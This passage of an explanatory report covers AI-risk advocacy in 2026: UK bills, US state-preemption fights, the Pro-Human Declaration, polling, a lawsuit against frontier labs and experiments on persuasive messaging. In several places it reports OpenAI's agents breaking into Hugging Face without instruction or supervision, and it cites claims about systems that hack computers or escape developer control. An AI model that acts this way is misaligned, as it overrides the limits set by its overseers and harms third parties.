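| NC12 (Sobel, March 2026) | Let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency | Discussed in the Commons on 16 June without a vote; not in the bill that MPs passed |
| Lords kill-switch amendment (Clement-Jones, September 2026) | Much the same as NC12 | Proposed in the Lords, where the bill had reached its report stage, one of the last |
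| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (Sobel, September 2026) | Ban superintelligence in the UK and require ministers to seek a global ban | Introduced in the Commons; the government won't support it |
| Government amendment on AI incidents (October 2026) | Help the government investigate AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats | Tabled on 19 October; later regulations will settle the details |

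The government's amendment is the most likely of the four to become law, and the only one that ControlAI and its supporters didn't propose. The campaign had spent seven months asking for AI powers in the same bill, but the Hugging Face attack had also given ministers a strong reason to act, so the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that the campaign influenced them.

#### What happened to the warning about extinction

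The campaign put less emphasis on extinction as it moved from a statement to legislation. Lawyers can define an attack on a network much more easily than a threat to humanity, and a minister can act on it sooner. The focus on security has also brought in a different aim. By July, Baroness Berger was leading the call for formal recognition of the threat. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean both guardrails on superintelligence and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. That investment need not mean building superintelligence, and ControlAI's statement itself praises specialised systems. But a government could deliver the investment, call it a security policy and leave out the guardrails.

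### Canada as a second case

ControlAI has tried the same method in Canada, where one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or roughly 11 a month. In the UK, García Martínez gave 140 first briefings in about 17 months, or about eight a month. The Canadian figures suggest that cold outreach can get a campaigner into meetings in another parliament. They don't include a count of signatures, so they can't be used to compare the two countries' conversion rates.

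The most visible result was a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), says his organisation's work led to them. He and a colleague testified. Other witnesses included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the computer scientist David Krueger.

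Hearings put these warnings on the public record and let legislators question the people making them, which a signed statement doesn't do. But the witnesses Miotti names mostly share ControlAI's view of superintelligence, so their appearance is stronger evidence of access to legislators than of legislators' agreement. Miotti is also describing his own organisation's success. Canadian legislators had other reasons to take an interest, since Hinton and Bengio both live in Canada and had been warning about AI for years. A committee member's account of why the hearings took place would be better evidence of what the briefings contributed.

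ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence. In the United States, with slightly more than one full-time adviser over a similar period, it met only 18 members of Congress but briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices. In the UK, 126 of García Martínez's 140 first briefings were with parliamentarians themselves. An adviser in Washington therefore depends much more on aides to pass the message on.

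## How have US groups built support across party lines?

US groups from left and right first found common ground in opposing a federal law that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Technology companies and their allies in Washington have repeatedly sought such a law, known as preemption, since 2025. The groups could oppose it without agreeing on what AI laws should say, because each had its own state laws to protect. In Britain, by contrast, ControlAI sought support by asking politicians of every party to sign the same text.

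### The fight over state laws

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in a 2025 budget bill. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, organised a letter opposing it. The signatories expected to "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the bill, but they all opposed this one. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The amendment came from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which protects musicians from unauthorised AI copies of their voices.

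Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. More than 250 organisations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), and Congress left preemption out of the bill in December. Four days after Congress released the bill's text, President Trump used an executive order to direct a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

The third attempt was more modest and had a Democratic sponsor. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but still let them regulate how people use AI.

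Two weeks later, more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. Their letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), argued that nobody can separate building a model from using it so neatly. The main way to stop a model from helping someone make a bioweapon is to train it not to, and training is part of building. A company could therefore claim that almost any state rule on a model's behaviour regulates development. Even if the claim were weak, a state attorney general with a small budget might give up rather than face years of litigation against a very rich company.

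The groups illustrated their argument with harms that people already suffer. They wrote about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children or pushed them towards suicide, deepfakes of women and girls, and bias in hiring and medical care. They also mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, but not extinction or superintelligence. In Demand Progress' press release *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026), Colin McGlynn also began with children and deepfakes, then turned to automated decisions about health, jobs and the military. The complaint about jobs was more about unfair decisions than mass layoffs.

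Most of the signatories were unions, progressive groups, artists' associations and organisations of bereaved parents. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation was one of the few with a conservative following. The count is approximate because the list includes the Minnesota House of Representatives and State Senate, presumably to represent individual members who signed.

Much of the Republican opposition came from state politicians. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a separate letter against the three-year freeze. One was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican and former Google sales manager. His bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a committee without dissent but died after the White House told Utah's senate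 leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Local issues may have decided that race, but opposing the White House on AI didn't stop him from winning.

Opponents of preemption also tailored their case to the legislator. When Tech Oversight (2026) published a letter against preemption in May, it named laws at risk in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, including one against deepfake revenge pornography.

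#### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preempting state AI laws say that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the House AI draft, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that the country could regulate itself "into falling behind China". According to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025), Trump made both an economic and a cultural argument in November 2025, the latter accusing some states of trying to build diversity ideology into AI models.

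The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association's own economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate's reliability therefore depends on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

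Matt Schruers, the association's chief executive, gave a more practical example at a debate on 1 December. Some state laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal data those checks need. He added that small businesses would be least able to afford inconsistent rules and might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

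The two sides disagree about whether such a patchwork exists. Schruers' association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, while the June letter described the regulatory laws as few and deliberately consistent. Both could be right if most of the 131 laws put no duties on AI developers.

#### What happened to the bill

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills. The House Science Committee approved eleven of them in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would require developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside audits. It would also bar states from adding their own requirements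 in those areas.

On 19 November, Trahan announced a change to "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws remain in force. The June letter had asked for this change. But Trahan announced it 16 days after her party won control of Congress, which had weakened the industry's position regardless of the letter. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the new version.

### What "pro-human" lets each side keep

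Groups can block a bill together without a shared programme. The Future of Life Institute tried to write such a programme by bringing conservatives, progressives, unions and churches to workshops and then to a meeting in New Orleans. It published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, on 4 March 2026. The declaration contrasts a corporate "race to replace" people with AI tools that people control.

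The declaration's supporters include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed it, as they had the statement on superintelligence. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, also signed the declaration.

Each group can find its own priorities among the 33 principles.

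| Supporters | What they can claim | What the declaration leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Religious and family groups | Protection of family, faith and community; no legal personhood for AI | Which uses of AI in care, teaching or worship are acceptable |
| Unions | Broadly shared gains; democratic support for major changes to work | Whether to tax companies, limit layoffs or give workers a veto |
| Child-safety groups | Tests of chatbots before release; no exploiting children's emotional attachment | Who runs the tests, and what result should block a product |
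| AI safety campaigns | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support; off-switches | Who decides that a consensus exists, and how to deal with China |
| Critics of big technology companies | No AI monopolies or bailouts; criminal penalties for some executives | Whether to break up existing companies |
| Civil libertarians | Free speech, religious freedom, control over personal data | How much power regulators need to enforce the rest |

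Supporters of the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* don't have to accept every line. In one version, they agree only with the "spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for users' control of their data, signed with a note saying that the provisions on liability and competition still needed work.

Some conservatives associate the term "AI safety" with speech codes, and some progressives associate it with science fiction. The word "pro-human" avoids these associations, and it makes opponents seem to be against people. But anyone can claim to be pro-human, including companies that say their products will cure diseases.

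The institute backed the idea with money and local partners. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In March, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI.

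#### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the institute brought nearly 300 people to a Washington ballroom for a Pro-Human Assembly. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke, followed by Bannon. The programme also included Blackburn, the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals.

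Sanders and Bannon both blamed technology leaders. Sanders said these leaders were making decisions for profit with almost no input from the public. Bannon insisted, "We're not doomers," and said the leaders had money and power but not people's trust, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

Sanders and Bannon proposed conflicting remedies. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories, which would be unlikely to encourage Xi to sign a treaty. Stan (2026), in *Hit the brakes*, reports that Bannon also thought Congress would be too slow and preferred executive action, which would leave the decision to Trump.

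Both camps see a use for export controls on chips. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told the Assembly that the controls could help keep dangerous systems from spreading, according to Common Dreams (2026). He would use them alongside a treaty, while Bannon wants to win a contest with China.

Other speakers had priorities they would not trade away. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, told Axios that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in return for a good law on children's online safety. Lawmakers often build majorities through such trades. Before the event, Curi (2026) concluded in *Scoop* that nobody yet knew whether these unusual alliances would produce policy.

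In December 2025, a conservative columnist wrote in The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI* that he shared Sanders' fears about jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies. He expected they would disagree about solutions because he distrusts sweeping regulation, but he didn't think the market could solve the problem alone either.

### The Sanders–Casar bill and its poll

Sanders and Casar announced their own proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in early September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist being shut down. It would also halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules and begun reviewing models. Casar compared this to grounding planes that don't respond to their pilots.

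On 9 September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm and think tank, published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams, also a progressive outlet, reported the results.

| Voters | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|
| All | 68% (25% opposed) |
| Democrats | 72% |
| Independents and supporters of other parties | 70% |
| Republicans | 63% |

Majorities this large are too large to be due to chance. A sample of 1,300 has a margin of error of about three points, and if a third of the sample were Republicans, the margin for Republicans would be about five.

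The wording is a bigger worry. As Common Dreams describes it, the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so the result doesn't show how many people want each. Someone might support banning a machine that resists being switched off but oppose stopping work on a better medical chatbot. Common Dreams doesn't quote the full question or say whether respondents heard the argument about China. It also doesn't say whether they knew the idea came from Sanders, which would probably have reduced Republican support.

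A progressive pollster may favour wording that helps progressive bills, but its results can still be accurate. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) used a better format in February, giving 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements, which makes it harder for people to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. It found that 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for that policy, so the two polls share a bias in favour of limits, but only a very large bias could turn a minority into more than two-thirds.

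### The arguments against a slowdown

On 14 September, Trump responded to the campaigners and to the company chiefs who had just called for slower development. He wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Boston 25 News.

Trump has called climate change a hoax for years, and comparing AI risk to climate change appeals to people who think experts exaggerate distant dangers to gain control over the economy. They have some reason to be more doubtful about AI, because scientists can measure carbon dioxide and rising temperatures, whereas estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are mostly personal judgements. But the comparison fails in another respect, because oil companies spent decades casting doubt on climate science,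 while the heads of several AI companies have warned about their own products. Anyone who calls those warnings a hoax has to explain what the companies gain from them. Some critics on the left say the warnings make the products seem powerful.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gives a different reason for distrusting them. In a company post quoted in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), he objected to the view that people can be kept safe from AI only through "an extreme concentration of power". A licensing system could protect the few companies that can afford to comply, but Meta also has a commercial interest in avoiding limits.

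Republican leaders in Congress rely more on competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and companies should be responsible for policing safety. Senator Ted Cruz has said that if killer robots are inevitable, he would rather they were American. Their strongest point is that Congress can bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so a pause by one country might only change who leads.

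Casar replied that Chinese models depend on American technology, so slowing American development would slow China too. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. This gives his argument some support, but it doesn't show how long China would stay behind if its companies had less to copy. Sanders responds by proposing the treaty, and cites Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev as a precedent.

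### Election money and the midterms

AI companies and their executives also tried to influence congressional elections. The Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million for industry-affiliated groups includes money from Anthropic, which funded supporters of safeguards, so not all of that money went to opposing regulation. The main super PAC on the other side was Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who want a single set of national rules, arguing that conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation.

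Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the state's law on frontier AI safety. Bores lost his congressional primary in June. The defeat may have made other candidates wary of angering the industry, but he was competing with several well-known Democrats for a Manhattan seat, so one can't attribute the result to the super PAC's money. By October, Transformer reported that the super PAC had suffered setbacks and that committees favouring safety were gaining ground.

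Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But that figure combines two issues, and voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have had no opinion about superintelligence. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, deliberately linked the two by calling for a pause on both AI models and data centres.

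#### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Party leaders have moved further apart on AI than voters have. Democrats campaigned on regulating AI, while the Republican president calls the most serious warnings a hoax. Trahan may now advance the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author. Democratic and Republican voters were only nine points apart in the Data for Progress poll.

Some Republican politicians also still want limits on AI. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and one of its three chairs is Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. More than two dozen members have joined, and they plan to help write bills and investigate AI malfunctions. But the caucus also promises to protect American leadership in AI, so Republicans who join it commit to much less than they would by supporting a pause.

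Agreement between the parties can disappear quickly, as it did on climate change. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised voters he would act on the greenhouse effect, but within two decades the parties were far apart on the issue. They could divide over AI safety too if Republicans come to see safety laws as a Democratic attack on Trump.

Campaigners need support from both parties, even with Democrats in charge of Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

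### Taking the warnings to court

On 12 November, nine days after the election, four nonprofits tried a route that doesn't depend on Congress by suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They asked the court to order the companies not to develop or deploy any system more capable than their best current model.

The four plaintiffs come from different political traditions. They include Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded, and the Alliance for Secure AI, whose chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, is a Republican strategist. The other two are the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former Democratic attorney general of New Jersey.

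They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful business practices and allows a judge to order a company to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves or build their successors
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
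- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the groups also say the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or property of the community. They cite incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to show that the danger has begun. They add that California law doesn't let a developer escape liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own.

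The plaintiffs also needed an injury of their own. They say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. The nonprofits will have to show that they spent the resources on their existing mission and not just on preparing a lawsuit.

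#### The defendants as witnesses

The most unusual part of the case is its use of the companies' own words. The plaintiffs quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go very badly, and Elon Musk on the possible destruction of civilisation. They also cite a financial filing from two days before the suit, in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

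When a group cites warnings from AI companies' own leaders, a judge who has never heard of the Heat Initiative doesn't have to take its word about the danger, and the companies can hardly dismiss those leaders as alarmists. Steinhauser said in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* that executives had warned of catastrophic risks for years and kept racing anyway.

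The quotations are weaker as legal evidence than as publicity. Altman added that there would be great companies in the meantime, which sounds more like a dark joke than an admission. Amodei was estimating how AI might turn out for the world, not the risk from Anthropic's products. Zuckerberg has said that AI will benefit humanity, so other people's warnings do little to show what Meta believed. A company can also truthfully say that an activity is risky without breaking the law. If the tactic succeeds, lawyers may advise executives to stop discussing the dangers in public.

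The court has not yet ruled on the requested order, which would be far more drastic than anything in the FRONTIER Act. A judge may decide that only legislators should make such a choice. The order would also leave Chinese developers free to continue.

State officials from both parties are asking for narrower orders. Florida's Republican Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June, mostly over harm to children and other users. In September he asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request is pending. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. These cases all rest on state law, so the companies would have a new defence if Congress stopped states from regulating how developers build AI.

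## Which messages move the public, according to experiments?

American campaigners chose words such as "pro-human" partly to keep their allies together. Researchers have separately tested how ordinary people respond to different messages about AI. In one American test, people said warnings about jobs and children were more likely than warnings about extinction to make them act. In a larger experiment in three countries, a warning about jobs made people want politicians to do more, but it didn't make them more willing to sign a petition.

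An opinion poll can't identify the most persuasive message, because people can agree with a statement and still care more about other things. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59 per cent of the public agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and 26 per cent disagreed. Among those who disagreed, 36 per cent said other priorities were more important, and climate change came up especially often.

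Researchers call an issue's rank among people's concerns its salience. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to the Centre for Future Generations, respondents ranked the use of AI as a lower concern than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

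### Three ways to test a message

| Design | What participants do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking test | Pick the most and least compelling of several messages | Which messages people prefer to others | Whether any message changes anyone's mind |
| Randomised survey experiment | Read one message or none, chosen at random, then answer questions | How far the message changes people's answers on average | Whether the change lasts or leads to action, unless researchers check later |
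| Conjoint experiment | Choose between policy packages whose features vary at random | How much each feature adds to a package's appeal | Which argument would make people want the package |

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before anyone reads a message. If 64 per cent of people who read nothing want politicians to intervene, and 71 per cent of those who read a warning do, then the warning caused the difference, apart from chance variation.

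*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, before and after the talk. It had no comparison group, so any change might have come from the talk or from answering the same questions twice. The audience had also chosen to attend, so other people might react differently.

### Jobs and children rank above extinction

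The ranking test appears in the Centre for Future Generations paper by Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues from the foundation, the Centre and the campaign agency Blue State. They doubt whether warnings of extinction can mobilise the public. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

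Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

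That makes 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

A message that respondents picked as most compelling 1,300 times and as least compelling 600 times would score (1,300 − 600) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.20. With 500 and 1,200 picks, it would score about −0.20. If everyone chose at random, they would pick each message as most compelling in about a quarter of its showings and as least compelling equally often, so it would score about zero. With so many showings, chance would rarely move a score by more than a few hundredths, so even a fairly small survey can distinguish strong messages from weak ones.

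Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children scored more alike than those on any other theme, which suggests that their exact wording mattered less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Respondents more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk ranked last.

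In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. In their abstract, however, they write that it did worst in every group.

#### Why a low rank doesn't mean no effect

A ranking test gives some messages low scores even if every message is persuasive, because each question yields one "most" and one "least", so the 18 scores must average about zero. Suppose 5 per cent of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 8 per cent would sign after a message about extinction, and 12 per cent after one about jobs. The extinction message would lose most comparisons with the jobs message, yet it would raise signatures by more than half. One message would also come top even if none of them changed anyone's behaviour.

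Distinguishing these cases requires an experiment with a control group. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had one, and headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing that kind of harm.

Each theme had three messages, so one bad sentence can also lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, where respondents disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. Better writing might help existential risk too, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its approach, such as describing a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story.

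The researchers' own focus groups suggest that the winning theme, jobs, may not lead people to act politically. Participants worried a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected the worry with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. People like this may pick a message about jobs in a survey but respond by improving their own job prospects rather than by writing to a senator.

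Trippenbach and colleagues still want campaigners to work on catastrophic risk. They hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to testing before release, independent audits and liability for harm, and that governments could then use the same rules against greater dangers. They admit that legislators might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. The ranking test can't show which outcome is more likely, because it compared messages, not the laws they might lead to.

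### Does a warning about jobs lead to action?

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested a warning about jobs against no message. They registered their plans in advance and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024.

Each participant read one of three statements by an imaginary politician, or none. The optimistic politician said automation and AI would create jobs and promised to promote them. The pessimistic one said these technologies would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

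Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave reasons. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements, or refuse them all. The table shows how their answers differed from those of a control group of 3,304 people who read nothing. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition.

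| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Give job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement clearly changed opinions, but it didn't make people more willing to sign. This is hard to reconcile with the ranking test, in which Americans said messages about jobs were the most likely to make them act. One possible explanation is that everyone in Battiston and colleagues' survey, including the control group, had just answered questions about robots, AI and employment. The subject was already on their minds, so a politician's warning may have added little.

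The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, because willingness to sign fell only among people who had read the optimistic or balanced statement. On this evidence, campaigners have no reason to fear that a plain warning about jobs will put people off.

#### From saying to signing

Across the whole sample, about 43 per cent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent did. The gap may exaggerate people's lack of commitment, because the polling company allowed the link to Change.org only at the end of the survey, when some participants were probably tired. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so even this experiment doesn't show which message produced more signatures.

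The effects on opinion didn't last either. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or support for any particular policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had collapsed, and AI campaigners also have to compete with such news for people's attention.

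Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University gave people different forecasts of when "transformative" AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates similarly made people slightly more worried, but didn't significantly change their views about government safety nets.

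#### Did the messages divide people?

Battiston and colleagues also asked why politicians had said so little about AI. Parties often look for issues that divide voters, but these statements mostly brought voters' views closer together. The optimistic statement mainly affected pessimists, while the warnings mainly affected optimists. Among people willing to sign a petition, those who had read the optimistic or balanced statement were 4 to 6 points more likely than the control group to choose the balanced one.

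However, the statements increased division among people over 65, people who were neither working nor studying, and those whose jobs were most exposed to AI. A party that wanted to politicize AI could start with these groups.

The finding about parties also reflects when the study was done. In late 2024, AI barely featured in party programmes, and the participants were reacting to fictional politicians. By the 2026 American midterms, leaders of both parties had taken sides, so voters could judge a message by who had said it.

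### Should campaigners describe AI as a tool?

Other experiments concern how to describe AI itself. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that tests messages on social issues, published a guide for advocates called *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It advises them to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, to add that AI isn't aware or conscious, and to explain that people choose the data, design the systems and use the results.

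The institute wants the public to understand how AI can repeat society's prejudices. One of its examples is software that sends police to districts where they have made many arrests before. If police have long patrolled black neighbourhoods more heavily, the software will send them back there based on their arrest records. Someone who thinks of AI as an objective machine may miss the human decisions behind that result.

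#### What FrameWorks tested

In a methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute reports research with 8,255 people in the United States. Three survey experiments included 7,867 of them, and the rest took part in a pilot survey, 100 short interviews and six focus groups. The institute says the testing took place between December 2022 and August 2024, but it also gives July 2022 as the start of the surveys. Either way, the testing ended nearly two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

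Survey participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, or read nothing, and then rated statements about AI and regulation. The last survey divided 3,379 people among 14 message groups and a control group, with about 225 people in each.

The messages had small effects. Reading about the humans behind AI lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4 to 6 per cent compared with the control group. A message that AI "echoes" society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by only 1.75 per cent, or by 6.5 per cent when it added that AI echoes the interests of powerful people. These are relative changes, so if the control group averaged 60 on the institute's 100-point scale, 6.5 per cent would be about four points. With 14 messages and several outcomes, a few results would be statistically significant by chance.

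#### Quieting existential fears

FrameWorks says its definition pushes existential fears into the background, so they no longer distract people from what they can control. The evidence for this comes from the interviews and focus groups, not the surveys. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read that AI isn't conscious.

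Groups that warn of loss of control, by contrast, want people to take that danger seriously enough to demand limits. They can also point out that the reassurance doesn't follow, because a system need not be conscious to escape human control. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whether or not they were conscious.

FrameWorks' surveys can't show which approach would win more support for regulation. FrameWorks tested messages about bias, data, human involvement and corporate power, but didn't compare them with a warning about loss of control. It also counted the belief that AI can do everything it needs without humans as a misconception. That was reasonable for the systems of 2023, but it means that a message that only reassures people can appear to have educated them.

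#### Does the advice still work for agents?

Weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public, the FrameWorks Institute published a toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The toolkit still advises advocates not to describe AI as having its own intentions, motivations or agency. It now also defines AI as using patterns in data to make predictions or support decisions.

"Decision support" is a fairly good description of software that scores welfare claims, but a poor one of an agent that plans a long series of steps, uses other people's computers and works unsupervised. An audience that has learned to think of AI as decision support may find an attack by such an agent hard to understand, and may stop trusting the advocate who taught them.

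The advice to keep people in the story has held up better, because an account of the attack that left out OpenAI's decisions would obscure the company's responsibility. But nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so an account that mentions only human choices is also incomplete.

Advocates could combine the two by saying that a company chose to run systems that can act without supervision and then failed to supervise them. This keeps the blame on people, as FrameWorks wants, and also explains why a regulator might require containment and an off-switch. FrameWorks did not test this message, so its effect on the public is unknown.

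### Which rules do people choose?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) tested how people respond to policies campaigners could ask for, rather than to arguments. In December 2025, the two political scientists, both based in Sweden, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

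Participants made nine choices between two proposals, three each for AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal combined three features:

- It would either strengthen people's safety against AI's harms or strengthen innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply either nationally or internationally.

There are eight possible combinations. Someone might have to choose between national safety rules developed by firms and international innovation rules developed by governments. A single choice doesn't show which feature mattered most to that person, but because the features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate the effect of each one by averaging over roughly 128,000 choices.

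Safety mattered most. Participants chose proposals with that aim 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation, or about 56 per cent of the time against 44. This understates their preference, because in three-sevenths of the comparisons both proposals had the same aim. In those cases one safety proposal beats another, or one innovation proposal beats another, and the average is always 50 per cent. If *s* is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then:

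(3/7 × 50%) + (4/7 × *s*) = 56%

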